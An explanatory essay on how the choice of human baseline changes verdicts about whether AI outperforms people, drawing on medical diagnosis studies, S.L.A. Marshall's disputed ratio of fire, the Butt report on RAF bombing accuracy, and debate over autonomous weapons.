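# Choosing honest human baselines when judging whether AI outperforms people

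## What is a human baseline, and why does its choice change the verdict?

A human baseline is the measured or assumed human performance with which someone compares an AI system. Any claim that a machine is "superhuman", "at human level" or better than people depends on one, even when the speaker does not name it. Hospitals that buy diagnostic software make such comparisons, as do regulators of driverless cars, military lawyers and the companies that build AI models. These comparisons predate modern AI; in the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl set out conditions for a fair contest between clinicians and statistical formulas.

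According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about artificial general intelligence, nobody can score "better than a human" without first fixing "which human, at what". The median adult, the well-educated adult, the domain expert and humanity as a whole set different thresholds. Other baselines also matter for practical decisions, including the best expert, the average expert, the general public, and an ideal performer who never tires or makes mistakes. Another is the average practitioner at work, who may be busier and less specialized than the experts who volunteer for studies. The baseline can also be the status quo process, meaning the whole way the work is done now, including its checks, tools and second opinions.

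A baseline's reference population is the group of people it stands for. AI projects from 2026 chose very different ones. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and would report what percentage of the sample a system outperforms. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) want to compare scores with the whole world's population. They complain that AI researchers tend to use whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers.

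For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experienced researchers to design machine-learning experiments, assigned at least two researchers to each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 reached the same score in less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn point out that this ratio depends on the skill of the people they recruited. It would have been higher if they had used the average attempt, and probably lower if they had hired ten experts for every task.

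Baselines also differ in whether they are observed or idealized. An observed baseline comes from what real people did, in a test or at work. An idealized baseline describes how people would perform without fatigue, fear, bias, distraction or error. The best expert's record is an observed baseline because that person is real, though rare, while no record exists for an ideal performer.

### One machine, five baselines

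The numbers in this example are invented. A machine reads 1,000 medical scans and gets 850 right. The hospital has five accuracy figures for its own specialists on the same scans.

| Baseline | Right in 1,000 | Machine's margin | Does the machine "outperform"? | Decision the figure could inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialist | 900 | −50 | No | Who should read the scans that matter most |
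| Average specialist | 840 | +10 | On this count, yes; the margin is too small to rely on | Whether a patient who would see one specialist by day does about as well with the machine |
| The same specialists on a night shift | 780 | +70 | Yes | Whether to use the machine at night |
| Two specialists checking each other | 880 | −30 | No | Whether the machine can replace double reading |
| Specialists by their own report | 950 | −100 | Nobody has tested it | None about accuracy; perhaps how much persuading the specialists will need |

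A salesperson who tells the hospital that the machine outperforms specialists and a critic who denies it can each cite an accurate row of the table. The relevant comparison depends on what the hospital does now. If two specialists read every scan, the status quo process scores 880, and replacing them with the machine would add 30 errors per thousand scans. If a single specialist works alone at night, the status quo process scores 780, and the machine would remove 70 errors per thousand. The same hospital could therefore sensibly reject the machine during the day and use it at night. Neither decision depends on the average specialist's score, though that score would probably make the headline.

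The machine has to be tested on night scans before anyone compares it with night staff, because emergency scans may be harder to read. The assumed fall from 840 to 780 at night is also larger than the evidence on radiologists justifies. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a review, reports major discrepancy rates of 0.13 percent by day and 0.14 percent overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rates were 0.15 and 0.23 percent. Another analysis in the same review found the highest rates between 5 and 10 p.m. Discrepancy rates are a different measure from accuracy, but a hospital that wants a night baseline clearly has to collect its own.

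Second opinions can improve accuracy considerably. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, used 1,572 online teaching cases attempted by doctors and medical students. Individuals had the right diagnosis among their top three in 62.5 percent of cases. Merging the lists of two people raised that figure by 12.5 points, merging five raised it by 17.8, and groups of nine reached 85.6 percent. A machine that scored 78 percent on those cases would beat an individual and a pair but lose to a group of five. Only about a fifth of the participants were fully trained attending physicians, however, and teaching cases are tidier than real ones. A group can even outperform its best member, as Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) found for mammograms in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*.

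### How much of the margin is luck?

A thousand scans are a sample of all the scans the hospital will ever see, and another thousand would give somewhat different counts because of sampling error. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 1.1 percentage points for 850 right in 1,000. If the machine and the average specialist had read separate sets of scans, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 1-point difference between them would run from about −2.2 to +4.2 points, so a machine slightly worse than the specialist could easily have produced that result.

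Because the machine and the specialists read the same scans, a more sensitive test can compare them using only the scans that one got right and the other got wrong. Treat the average specialist as a single reader, and suppose the machine alone is right on 80 scans and the specialist alone on 70. Tossing a coin for each of those 150 scans would often give a gap of ten or more. If the counts were instead 15 and 5, the totals would still be 850 and 840, but coin tosses would produce a split that lopsided only about 4 percent of the time. Barnett and colleagues used a paired test like this. Their results also show that having fewer cases makes estimates less precise. The interval for individuals ran from 60.1 to 64.9 percent on the full set of cases, while the interval for specialists in their own field, who had solved only 166, ran from 59.1 to 73.5 percent.

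The people tested are also a sample, which matters most when the baseline is the best specialist. If twenty specialists each have an 84 percent chance of reading any scan correctly, and their errors are independent, the top scorer after 1,000 scans each will have about 862 right on average, rather than 840. That is enough to beat the machine through luck alone. The top score also tends to rise as researchers recruit more people. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest scorer in their sample and noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

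### Right according to what?

To count right answers, researchers need a ground truth, the outcome or answer against which they score both people and machine. For a scan, it might be a later biopsy. Where no such outcome exists, researchers often use the answer experts agree on, though experts can agree on a wrong answer.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes experts who tried to predict the results of A/B tests, in which companies show two versions of a web page to different visitors and measure which does better. Working from screenshots, the experts picked the winner 48.5 percent of the time, no better than chance. A majority vote of fifteen experts picked 24 winners out of 50. Pooling had helped the diagnosticians because their mistakes partly cancelled out, but the web experts all shared the same mistaken folk wisdom. If researchers had taken the experts' consensus as the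 ground truth, the experts would have looked competent, and so would any machine that had learned their beliefs.

Written answer keys also contain errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in the keys to 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. On those questions, a machine that had learned the key's errors could outscore a person who knew the correct answers.

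### Idealization

People idealize the baseline when they compare a machine with an imaginary person. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls one form of this "anthropofabulation", which means scoring a nonhuman against an inflated picture of human ability that comes from introspection or cultural tradition. One example is the complaint that neural networks need far more training examples than children do. People would ordinarily count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as one example. Buckner counts the many angles from which the infant sees the toy and the replaying of memories during sleep, and arrives at tens of thousands. This rough figure does not prove that networks learn as infants do, but it does show that people making the complaint had not examined the human side of the comparison.

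Self-report is the easiest way to get an idealized number, so the specialists' self-reported 950 deserves no weight as a measure of accuracy. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, 70 percent of participants judged one case correctly and 35 percent judged another correctly, yet average confidence was only slightly lower on the second case, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with 7.2.

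Even when a human baseline comes from real people's test scores, the verdict can depend on whether the comparison is about what people can do or what they actually do. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows two terms from linguistics to make this distinction. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is how it behaves when it has to use that knowledge. For example, a native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed" still knows the past tense. Firestone wants comparisons between minds to allow for such slips. That is fair for a scientist who asks what a machine has learned, but a hospital needs to count the slips because they affect the care its patients receive.

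The gap between how people perform on a test and in practice can be large. In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, village and township doctors managed 81 percent of written cases correctly, but the figure was 45 percentage points lower when trained actors visited the same doctors posing as patients. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* reports that more and more studies find doctors describe more thorough care in answers to written cases than they give in the clinic. In *Rethinking assessment for practice readiness*, students in Malaysia had a median score of 91.67 percent in a structured practical exam and 0 percent with mystery shoppers. Part of the gap in the Malaysian results is an artefact of the scoring, because the exam averaged many items over three stations, so missing one safety-critical item lowered a student's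 score only slightly.

Using the 81 percent as the rural doctors' baseline idealizes them, even though the data are good. But it would be just as wrong to compare a machine's score on written cases to the doctors' score with the actors, because the machine might also lose 45 points in the clinic.

Idealizing people usually makes the machine look worse, but it makes the machine look better when the case for using it depends on human supervision. Suppose the hospital promises that a specialist will check every answer the machine gives. If the specialist catches 95 percent of the 150 errors and spoils none of the correct answers, the pair gets about 992 scans right. If the specialist is tired, trusts the machine and catches only half the errors, they get 925 right. The machine is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the assumption about the specialist.

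### Poor measurement

A baseline that describes real people can also be wrong if they were measured badly. S.L.A. Marshall's ratio of fire, the share of infantrymen who fire their weapons in an action, is a famous example, and historians dispute whether he had the data to support it. In AI research, *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) found studies that omitted how many people had taken the test or how expert they were. One well-known image-recognition comparison used a single annotator as its human baseline.

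A poorly chosen baseline often understates what people can do, which makes the machine look better. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which machines had overtaken people. On one reading task, the human score came from crowdworkers who earned $3.60 an hour. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which an AI system solved at least 80 percent of 304 published diagnostic puzzles, while 21 physicians averaged 20 percent. The physicians were generalists, the puzzles were extreme cases, and the study's rules barred the physicians from using search engines or asking colleagues. Their score is a fair measure of generalists working without help, but few patients with a baffling disease would choose that as the alternative to a machine.

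Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, advises readers to check the humans first whenever an AI has beaten them. In Collins's example, raters judged 78 percent of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions good or very good, against 22 percent of the physicians' answers. The physicians had written theirs as replies on the internet forum Reddit, so the result provides some evidence about forum replies but little about consultations.

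Poor measurement can also overstate human performance. Cowley and colleagues warn that human participants may bring past experience that the machine has had no chance to acquire. Combining people's answers by vote can also raise the human score. Declerck and colleagues found that the human score of 80 percent on one SuperGLUE task was an average over individuals, while the score of 93.6 percent on another came from majority votes of five people. The leaderboard listed both under "human baselines", so a machine had to beat individual performance on one task and group performance on the other.

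Readers could see much of this if researchers published a few facts about the people they tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk from AI models, calls for the number of participants in the human baseline, the statistical uncertainty of their score, and any important differences between their test and the machine's. For the invented hospital, that would mean stating how many specialists the 840 figure was based on, how much their scores varied, and whether they saw the patient's history when the machine did not.

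## What can be learned when human performance was badly recorded, as in combat?

A baseline for soldiers in the Second World War has to come from what people wrote down at the time, because researchers can't rerun the battles the way they could retest a hospital's specialists. The most famous such figure is the ratio of fire in *Men Against Fire* (1947) by S.L.A. Marshall, a Detroit newspaperman who served as a US Army historian during the war. Marshall claimed that no more than 15 to 20 percent of American infantrymen fired their weapons in battle. Soldiers, historians and weapons designers relied on this claim for about forty years before anyone looked hard for the data behind it.

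### Marshall's claim

Marshall defined the ratio in more than one way. Fredric Smoler quotes the key passages in his 1989 *American Heritage* article, "The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn't Shoot". In one, Marshall wrote that on average no more than 15 percent of the men had fired any weapon at the enemy during an entire engagement, and that the best companies reached one man in four. In another, he wrote that 75 percent "will not fire or will not persist in firing". A rifleman who fired two shots and then stopped counts as a firer in the first passage but not in the second.

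Marshall said the evidence came from group interviews. He developed the method in November 1943 on Makin, a Pacific island where American troops had fought a confused battle at night. He questioned the survivors together for four days and fitted their accounts into a single story. He later interviewed units in Europe, and wrote that he had covered about 400 infantry companies in all.

Marshall thought that the ordinary healthy man had an inner resistance to killing, usually without knowing it, and would not take a life if he could avoid the responsibility. He attributed this resistance at least partly to upbringing, writing that a man raised in civilization learns to fear aggression until the fear "stays his trigger finger". Later writers often describe the resistance as inborn. Marshall also blamed ordinary fear, and compared infantry companies to offices in which a few people do most of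 the work. He believed the pattern held in every war, and that nobody had noticed it because nobody had collected the data.

The army changed its training, and Marshall said it did so because of his findings. He reported, from the same kind of interviews, that 55 percent of infantrymen fired in Korea and more than 90 percent in Vietnam. Dave Grossman, a former US Army Ranger and military psychologist, based his book *On Killing* on these numbers. He argues that nearly all healthy people have an innate resistance to killing and that modern armies have learned to condition soldiers out of it. *Killing for Their Country*, an essay by the Canadian military historian Engen (2023, first published in 2008), says that *On Killing* became required reading at the FBI Academy and part of the curriculum at West Point.

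Grossman describes the rise from 15 percent in Normandy to 90 percent in the Falklands War as a six-fold increase in combat effectiveness. That multiple depends on the Normandy figure. If 60 percent of the men there had fired, the increase would have been 1.5-fold. The comparison also compares Marshall's Americans with soldiers from another army in another war, and treats the share of men who shoot as a measure of how well they fight. Even people who accept the later figures disagree about the cause. Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall’s Men Against Fire*, mentions a study by Kelly Jordan that accepts Marshall's figures for Korea but attributes the increase to smaller squads and extra automatic weapons rather than better training.

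### The missing count

Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded a rifle company in Germany, came across Marshall's ratio in several respected histories of the war and thought it absurd. He asked how many six-man patrols an officer would have to send out to get one or two men willing to shoot. If each man had an independent 15 percent chance of being willing to shoot, 38 percent of these patrols would have had no one who was. Leinbaugh began looking for Marshall's source and took his doubts to Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, who published a critique in 1988.

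Spiller started with the number of interviews. According to American Heritage, Marshall gave his total as about 400 companies in the book, 603 in lectures to army officers, and "something over 500" by 1957. He said he needed two to four days to question a company about one day of fighting. Spiller calculated that, on generous assumptions, even 400 companies would have kept Marshall busy until October or November 1946, more than a year after the war ended. A 2007 HistoryNet article allows three days per company, which comes to 1,500 days for 500 companies and 1,800 for 600. Only about 640 days separated the Makin landing from Japan's surrender. At two days per company, with no travel or rest, Marshall could have interviewed about 320.

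This arithmetic damages Marshall's credibility, but it doesn't show that he had too little data. A hundred companies of 125 men would have given him 12,500 soldiers. If the share who fired varied between companies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average over 100 randomly chosen companies would have a standard error of only about 1 point, so a hundred careful interviews would have been enough.

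More seriously, nobody has found a count. Spiller looked through Marshall's letters and surviving field notebooks and saw no sign of the calculations that such a precise ratio would need. Leinbaugh found one set of interview notes in the archive of a Maryland National Guard division. The soldiers in them say repeatedly that they fired, and the notes contain no question about the ratio of fire. Chambers adds that Marshall claimed to have filled some 800 notebooks, most of which are still missing. A lost notebook could have contained a tally, but what Marshall's companions remembered makes this unlikely.

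John Westover, who assisted Marshall in Europe and was usually present at the interviews there, told Spiller he could not remember Marshall ever asking who had fired. Chambers found another witness, Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall on two or three outings in Korea in 1953. Marshall would sit in a bunker with about half a dozen enlisted men for an hour or two, ask what they had seen and done, and jot down a few notes. Firing came up only incidentally. Brennan had read *Men Against Fire* and asked whether its percentages were supportable. Marshall assured him they were, but Brennan could not recall a definite answer on whether anyone had tried to quantify them. Chambers concludes that the figure "was probably a guess". Brennan's testimony agrees with Westover's, but he was speaking 48 years later about a different war, so it bears only indirectly on what Marshall did in 1944.

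Marshall investigated the battle of Makin more thoroughly than any other. *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (Engen, 2011) cites a passage from his memoirs in which he recalls watching nervous, inexperienced troops there fire at anything that moved and at many things that did not. He decided not to report this at the time because he already believed that too little firing was the real problem. The official history, which two colleagues edited from Marshall's manuscript, does describe the shooting. In one episode, an engineer shouted that there were 150 Japanese soldiers in the trees, and a "wave of shooting hysteria" followed. The army therefore had the observation in its files, whether Marshall or his editors put it there, but Marshall later published a book arguing that soldiers fired too little.

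Heavy firing at Makin does not by itself refute a low ratio of fire, because the ratio is the share of men who fired, and an observer hears only the total volume of fire. Six men who fire 100 rounds each make twice as much noise as thirty men who fire ten each. Marshall's decision to set aside contrary evidence on his first assignment as a combat historian does count against him.

Critics have also shown that Marshall invented parts of his own past. He claimed to have led infantry in the First World War, but records show that he served in an engineer regiment, which built roads and delousing stations, and that he was commissioned only after the armistice. These false claims are a reason to want documents for anything he reported, though they don't prove that his counts were wrong.

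### What Marshall's defenders reply

Westover gave the fullest defence in a letter that American Heritage published as *U.S. Infantrymen Under Fire*. He called the claim of 400 or 600 interviews an obvious exaggeration and put the true number at perhaps a hundred, but said Marshall had also read scores of interviews by other army historians. Spiller had written that Westover remembered no private conversations about the ratio of fire, but Westover replied that he and Marshall had discussed it from their first meeting.

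Westover agreed that Marshall did not ask soldiers whether they had fired, and thought this was the right way to interview. He compared asking a group of soldiers who had fired the day before to asking schoolchildren who had brushed their teeth. He thought it was better to let the men reconstruct the fight and judge from their stories what each had done. This is reasonable, since people do overstate their own performance when asked directly. But stories give a percentage only if someone classifies every man and has a rule for those no story mentions. A quiet rifleman at the edge of the action might have fired all night without anyone bringing it up. Westover himself wrote that Marshall was "wrong in reporting a quantification of something that he couldn't quantify".

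Westover nevertheless believed that the generalizations held "the essence of truth". He had seen combat in Africa and Italy, where he met many men who hung back or moved only under direct orders. He admitted that watching inexperienced divisions may have influenced him and Marshall too much.

Some of Marshall's defenders thought the critics were mainly upset about an insult to American soldiers. A reader's letter in American Heritage (1989) pointed out that Marshall had meant his findings to apply to Western citizen armies in general. That may answer the charge of insult, but it makes the claim harder to support, because the interviews behind it were with Americans. Marshall's grandson, the journalist John Marshall, said that reports by other army historians in an archive in El Paso confirmed the ratio. History News Network's *Why Does the NYT Continue to Cite Historian S.L.A. Marshall* quotes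 the editor of *American Heritage*, who stood by Smoler's article but responded, "We don't know what the truth is." Counts from the El Paso reports would be the best evidence the defenders could offer. In 2003, Chambers still found the low ratios uncorroborated.

Marshall's defenders have some independent support. Engen, one of his harshest critics, acknowledges that a few wartime reports, nearly all American, complain of infantrymen who did not fire. Some of the American ones also praise soldiers for holding their fire or object to too much shooting. The reports are good evidence that some infantrymen did not fire and that some officers worried about it, but they don't show what percentage did not fire.

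The critics' witnesses have the same weakness. James Gavin, who commanded the 82nd Airborne Division, said that all of his infantry fired and that he knew because he was there, but no general could have watched every rifleman in a division. Neither Gavin's memory of 100 percent nor Marshall's intuition of 15 percent can establish the firing rate, although both men's impressions are compatible with a figure somewhere in between.

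In *SLAM-FEST* (Ford, Engen and colleagues, 2021), Matthew Ford, a historian of small arms, defended Marshall on different grounds, arguing that he was valuable because he gave weapons designers a slogan. Engineers already knew that soldiers shot badly, but infantry officers took pride in marksmanship and did not want to hear it. Marshall's ratio made the subject respectable and helped open the way for researchers to measure how soldiers used their rifles. Engen called this the best defence of Marshall he had heard, but it is a defence of the book's influence. A made-up number can start useful research, but it cannot serve as the human side of a comparison.

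### If the figure were right

Engen also makes an argument that does not depend on Marshall's honesty. Even if Marshall did interview hundreds of companies, and only 15 percent of the men fired in each action, his data could not show whether the same men held their fire every time. He rarely stayed with a company for more than a few days, so he would have had data on thousands of soldiers, each in a single action.

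Suppose a company of 100 men goes through ten actions, and 15 men fire in each. If the same 15 fire every time, the other 85 never fire. If a random 15 fire each time, the chance that a given man never fires is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20 percent, so about 80 of the men will have fired at least once. An interviewer who visits after a single action would find that 15 percent fired in either case, but only the first case suggests that most of the men cannot bring themselves to shoot.

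Knowing that a man did not fire also doesn't establish why. Engen lists fear, exhaustion, passive resistance, informal truces with the enemy, a lack of targets, orders to hold fire, and training in fire discipline, which means withholding fire until it will be most effective. Historians have documented each of these. An inborn resistance to killing is also possible, but it is the hardest explanation to prove. Grossman allows that people may overcome this resistance when they are in a group, under authority, or facing a fleeing enemy. Since soldiers in battle are nearly always in a group and under authority, few cases remain that could test the theory.

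Some riflemen must have not fired because they had no target. Leinbaugh pointed out that in a standard attack, each assaulting company kept one platoon in reserve, and larger units likewise held back a company or battalion. If a company had three rifle platoons, a third of its riflemen might have had no reason to shoot that day.

Fire discipline is more awkward for Marshall, because a company's ratio of fire could fall as its men got better at their work. The Canadian Army taught its infantry to hold its fire. A training letter of March 1943 relayed the view of officers back from North Africa that troops always opened fire too soon, which gave away their position and wasted ammunition. American soldiers whom the sociologist Samuel Stouffer surveyed during the war said that shooting before seeing a target was a far more common mistake among new replacements than freezing or lacking aggression.

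Trainers who accept the wrong baseline may teach the wrong lesson. Spiller told American Heritage about an inexperienced American lieutenant whose South Vietnamese patrol walked into an ambush in 1971. The experienced soldiers took cover and tried to work out where the enemy was. The lieutenant jumped up and began emptying his rifle. When a captain tackled him, he explained that only a quarter of troops fire in combat, so he had to set an example. In this account the lieutenant was acting on Marshall's figure, but one anecdote cannot establish that the figure got soldiers killed.

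### The evidence of silence

If four out of five riflemen did not fire, other people should have noticed. Engen (2023) went through more than 150 questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers filled in after fighting in Italy and north-west Europe. No officer mentioned soldiers failing to fire their weapons. The usual complaint was that the men fired too much, though a few officers described exhausted men or new replacements who took little part in the fighting. According to *Against A Noble Lie* (2021), on the history blog Book and Sword, the officers wrote within a few weeks of leaving combat, for readers inside the army, and anyone can consult the originals in Ottawa.

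More evidence comes from the Weapons Technical Staff Field Force, a British organization with a Canadian wing that studied how infantry weapons performed in action. Between June 1944 and May 1945 its teams investigated more than 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe, interviewing commanding officers, junior officers and private soldiers. They learned that the Sten submachine gun was unreliable and that the Lee-Enfield rifle worked well. They also reported that units in defence held their fire until the enemy was close, because hedges and woods limited how far they could see. As far as Engen could see, the teams found no widespread refusal to fight.

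These teams did much of what Marshall said he had done, and they left records. They didn't mention non-firing, but that is only weak evidence that it was rare. They were there to learn about weapons, so a soldier who said that his rifle worked well had answered their question, whether or not he had fired it at the enemy that week. A man who had hidden in a ditch had good reason not to mention it, and his officer might not have known. Evidence from British and Canadian companies also can't settle what American companies did.

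How much weight the teams' silence deserves depends on how likely they were to report non-firing if it was common. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that mass non-firing was equally likely to be common or rare in these companies, and that the teams would certainly have stayed silent if it was rare. If the teams had a 90 percent chance of reporting it when it was common, their silence cuts the probability that it was common from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If they had only a 40 percent chance, the probability falls to about 38 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real chance. Engen concedes that an absence of comments "is not positive evidence", but thinks that a staff devoted to how infantrymen used their weapons would have come across a problem on the scale Marshall described.

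The Canadian questionnaires deserve somewhat more weight, because officers were commenting on how their men fought and many mentioned the volume of fire. Here too, though, complaints about wasted ammunition are about how many rounds were fired, not how many men fired them. Engen's 2008 essay says that the questionnaires can disprove Marshall's ratio. The 2011 article makes the more cautious claim that it is premature to extend Marshall's findings beyond the soldiers he studied, which the evidence supports better.

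### Bomber crews and their photographs

Performance in combat can sometimes be measured. In 1941, crews of the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command flew to Germany and occupied Europe at night and reported on their return whether they had bombed the target. These reports had long been the only evidence, but by then the air force was fitting bombers with cameras that took a picture when the bombs dropped. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had a civil servant named David Bensusan-Butt compare the photographs with the crews' claims.

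Butt examined 633 photographs taken between 2 June and 25 July 1941 and delivered his report on 18 August. According to War History Online's *Revealing the Ineffectiveness of Early British Night-Bombing Raids*, the photographs covered more than 100 raids, 48 targets and over 500 individual flights. Butt's main finding, as the history site Back to Normandy quotes it, was that of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, "only one in three got within five miles". A circle of that radius covers about 79 square miles, so even aircraft in that third could have missed a factory or a whole town. Yet according to a briefing paper for the Cabinet from the same period, a large proportion of the bombs were hitting their targets.

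The crews were navigating in darkness over a blacked-out continent while people shot at them, and many who missed the target must have sincerely believed that they had found it. The photographs were a valuable outside check because they recorded where each aircraft had been, regardless of what its crew believed.

Butt's sample included only aircraft with cameras, which may not have been typical. Sampling error was not a serious concern, because a proportion of one third measured on 500 independent flights has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Senior air force commanders disputed the statistics and commissioned their own report. According to Military Wiki's *Butt Report*, that report used the damage to British cities to estimate that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns. The estimate concerned what a much larger force might do and did not address whether the existing crews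 were finding their targets.

Secondary accounts of Butt's findings also disagree. War History Online gives the share of bombers reporting success that came within five miles as one in five, rather than one in three. Military Wiki puts the figure at about 5 percent of all bombers that set out. If one in three of the recorded attackers came that close, the 5 percent figure would mean that only 15 percent of the bombers sent out were recorded as attacking, which is hard to believe. Butt's report survives, so a historian can check which aircraft each figure includes, but nobody can do the same for Marshall's 15 percent.

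### Tests for a historical baseline

Anyone using an old figure as a human baseline should first ask who counted and what they hoped to find. Bomber crews assessed their own accuracy. Marshall was already convinced that soldiers fired too little when he reached Makin, and Leinbaugh wanted to defend his company's honour. Someone with a stake in the result can still count correctly if the method allows for an unwelcome answer. Butt's method did, since a photograph of the right target would have proved the crew right.

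The method also has to treat every person in the group the same way. To measure the ratio of fire, a researcher would have to establish and record whether each man in a company had fired, including the men who could no longer answer. Marshall's group at Makin left out the dead and the badly wounded, and in Korea he spoke only to soldiers still on the line. If the men who fired most also attracted the most enemy fire, they would be missing from such interviews more often than the others, and the ratio would come out too low.

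Marshall's figure was the share of men who used their weapons in one engagement, but historians changed it as they copied it. John Keegan wrote that no more than about a quarter of fighting soldiers will use their weapons, even in highly motivated units. Max Hastings attributed to "American research" the finding that only 15 percent of riflemen did so in any given action, and applied it to "many regiments". Russell Weigley gave a range of 15 to 30 percent. A reader who found the ratio in all three books might have taken it for three separate pieces of evidence, but all three historians got it from Marshall.

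Later researchers can correct a figure when records survive, but without records it is more honest to claim less. Marshall's critics and defenders agree that some infantrymen did not fire in some actions, and the wartime complaints support this. Nobody has a sound estimate of how many, so a comparison should treat the share who fired as unknown. Replacing Marshall's 15 percent with a more comfortable 80 percent would be just as arbitrary.

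Even a perfect count of who fired may measure the wrong thing. In a hypothetical company of 100 men, 30 have a target and good reason to shoot, and 24 of them do. The other 70 should hold their fire, but 6 of them shoot. The ratio of fire is 30 percent, which Marshall would have considered poor, but 88 men did the right thing. If all 100 men in a second company shot at everything in the same position, the ratio of fire would be 100 percent, but only 30 men would have done the right thing. Someone comparing soldiers with an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, would need to know how many men did the right thing, which the ratio of fire doesn't show.

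## Are autonomous weapons compared with realistic soldiers?

Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that a machine could never follow the laws of war as well as a human soldier. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, says he thinks these critics are picturing an idealized soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably acts on his decisions. In his view, decades of psychological research show that nobody in combat meets that standard.

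Heller judges autonomous weapons by two rules of international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight. Distinction forbids soldiers to attack civilians intentionally. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Heller would accept an autonomous weapon in a given kind of fighting once it followed these rules at least as well as human soldiers do. He expects machines to meet this standard for distinction, because the rule depends mostly on visible things, such as uniforms, raised hands and white flags, and seldom on what a person intends. Weighing civilian lives against military advantage is harder to program, but he sees no reason to believe soldiers do it well either.

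### Children with toy guns

In 2012, the campaign group Human Rights Watch used an example to argue for human soldiers. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, yelling at them to stop. A soldier could recognize that the children are playing and the mother is afraid, while a machine might detect only two armed people and a third person running toward it.

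Heller expects machines to do well if the guns look like toys, because the task is then to recognize an object. If the guns look real but the mother shouts "put your toys down", he says, understanding her words is enough to tell that the guns are toys, and the machine may be able to translate them when the soldier can't. He concedes that a person would be better at recognizing play if the guns look real and she shouts nothing so clear.

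He then makes the soldier a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified of being killed and recently saw a close friend die. There is fighting all around, and the boys are fifteen. To spare them, the recruit has to read the mother's face as fear rather than anger, see that the boys are playing, conclude that they are not taking part in the fighting, and lower his weapon before he fires in self-defence. To use invented numbers, if he has a 90 percent chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, he will spare the boys 66 percent of the time. If exhaustion cuts the chance to 70 percent per step, he will spare them only 24 percent of the time.

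Heller distinguishes the ability to decide accurately from actually doing so, much as Firestone distinguishes competence from performance. The recruit would have understood the game after a night's sleep, but that doesn't help the boys when he is tired.

However, the tired recruit does not show that the machine would do better. Heller grants that a machine would struggle to recognize play in this case. If it fired at everyone who pointed a realistic gun, it would kill the boys every time, and a recruit who spared them 24 percent of the time would be the better choice. Its designers could make it wait, since it has no life of its own to protect, but then it would also wait when the guns were real. Nobody has measured the error rate of either the recruit or the machine. Heller's recruit is also no more typical than the clear-headed soldier Human Rights Watch imagined.

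### Experiments, disasters and surveys

Most of the evidence that Heller cites on human error comes from experiments. In one, 59 percent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. In another, police officers had to decide whether suspects were armed or surrendering. When the researchers made them anxious, almost 20 percent of their decisions were wrong, nearly double the rate for calmer officers. Students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to see guns in other people's hands. Experienced and novice naval officers showed the same biases when judging the threat from approaching aircraft, which weakens the case for simply training soldiers better.

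These experiments are good evidence that fear, exhaustion and expectation make people's decisions worse, but they do not measure how often soldiers attack the wrong person. Experimenters choose difficult cases so that they can see errors, and a 20 percent error rate on those cases could correspond to a much lower or higher rate on patrol. The participants were also students and police officers rather than infantry, and no machine took the same tests.

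Heller also cites real disasters. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The captain had come to believe the aircraft was hostile, and the crew ignored information from the ship's own combat system that it was climbing rather than descending. The case shows how a wrong first impression can persist despite contrary evidence. But writers choose such cases because they went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

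At least one of Heller's figures has the kind of problem he criticizes in other people's figures. He writes that nearly 90 percent of soldiers will kill in combat when they are legally entitled to, and supports this with a secondhand statistic that 90 percent of soldiers in Vietnam shot at the enemy. Shooting at someone is not the same as killing him, and the number is suspiciously close to the one Marshall reported for Vietnam as part of his ratio of fire.

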